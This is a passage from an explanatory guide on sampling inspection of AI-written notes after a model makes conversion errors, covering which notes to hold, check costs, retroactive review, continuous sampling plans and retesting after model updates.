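A team that wants to call its failure purely medical should therefore test notes outside medicine that require the same conversion. If thirty such notes contain no errors, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate on these notes is below about 10%, assuming the reviewer misses nothing. An auditor might not accept that as a high degree of certainty, for which the FRC gives no figure. The number of error-free notes the team needs depends on how serious an error would be.

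### What to do after a failure

The team should first stop sending out notes that might contain errors with the same cause. If it doesn't yet know the cause, it should hold notes that cover the same subject, require the same operation or come from the same conversations as the faulty ones, and release each group as tests clear it. In this case, the team's tests had found error rates of 30% in medicine and 28% in economics for notes that convert a risk or a rate, and 2% for the other notes.

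Suppose 100 medical notes and 400 economics notes are waiting, and 90 of the medical notes and 40 of the economics notes contain a conversion. The average error rate in economics is 4.6%, so checking a typical economics note saves $18.40, less than the $30 the check costs. But checking one of the 40 with a conversion saves $112. The team should hold those 40 and the 90 medical notes for checking, which would cost $3,900 and prevent about $15,300 in losses. The other 370 notes can go out after the team checks a small random sample of them.

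The reviewer would miss about eight of the 38 errors in the held notes. For a medical note with a conversion, one check cuts the chance of an error from 30% to 6%. If an error costs $500, a second, independent check by an equally good reviewer would save another $24, which is less than the check would cost. The second check would easily be worth its cost if the note were going to influence treatment.

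The team then needs to check the notes it has already released. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a similar step for office records, in which a company that finds too many errors in a sample may inspect every record from that period and redo the faulty ones. The team's period starts when the cause of the errors did, for example when the team adopted a new template. If nobody knows when that was, the reviewer can check a few notes from each earlier month, working backwards until the errors stop.

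For released notes, *L* in the cost rule should be the loss that a correction can still prevent. The team should check a note that a client will use next week before one that a client used last year. If a correction can still prevent only $50 of loss, checking an old medical note saves $12 on average, which is less than the check costs. The team might still owe the client a warning, which costs much less than a check. The warning should state which notes the team has rechecked and what it checked in them, so that nobody takes a corrected risk figure as proof that the dosages are right.

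For new notes, the team should try to remove the cause of the errors, for instance by requiring each note to give the rates in both groups so that a program can subtract them. In the meantime, the reviewer should check every note that converts a risk or a rate, in any subject, and start Dodge's plan with *i* = 50. If the repair lowers the error rate to 2%, she will need to check about 78 notes on average before 50 in a row look clean to her. If the error rate is still about 30%, the chance that any particular 50 notes all look clean to her is about one in a million.

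A partial repair is harder to spot. If 10% of notes still contain an error, there is about a 1.5% chance that 50 notes in a row will all look clean to her. She would then open only one note in ten, and would probably find an error and return to full checking within about the next 200 notes.

The team should write down its conditions for relaxing its checks before it sees the results, or it may settle for 30 clean notes when a deadline approaches. It could require a known cause, a repair that has stopped the error in repeated runs on the original three trials, and 50 clean notes in a row. It should also decide when to stop using the model for this work, such as after 200 notes without a clean run of 50. Under MIL-STD-1916, the US government can stop accepting a product if full checking goes on for long periods, and inspection restarts at the tightened level.

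The team should return to full checking whenever the model is updated or given a new template, search tool or system prompt. MIL-STD-1916 requires inspectors to do the same whenever the product or the conditions of production change, and after any interruption of more than three operating days. The interruption itself matters less for a model, which doesn't wear out while idle, but the developer may have changed something in the meantime.

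Restarting requires the reviewer to check at least 50 notes, which costs at least $1,500. If the team writes 100 notes with conversions each month and the model changes every month, she will have to keep checking most of them indefinitely. The team can avoid some of this cost by keeping an older version of the model for as long as the provider offers it.

The team can also test each new version on 20 trials whose correct figures it already knows. If the new version makes the old mistake on 30% of such trials, there is less than a one in a thousand chance that all 20 notes will be correct, and a program can easily compare the figures. If the new version fails, the team would keep the old one or find another repair. A pass wouldn't rule out a new kind of error, so the reviewer would still have to check some of the new version's ordinary notes.
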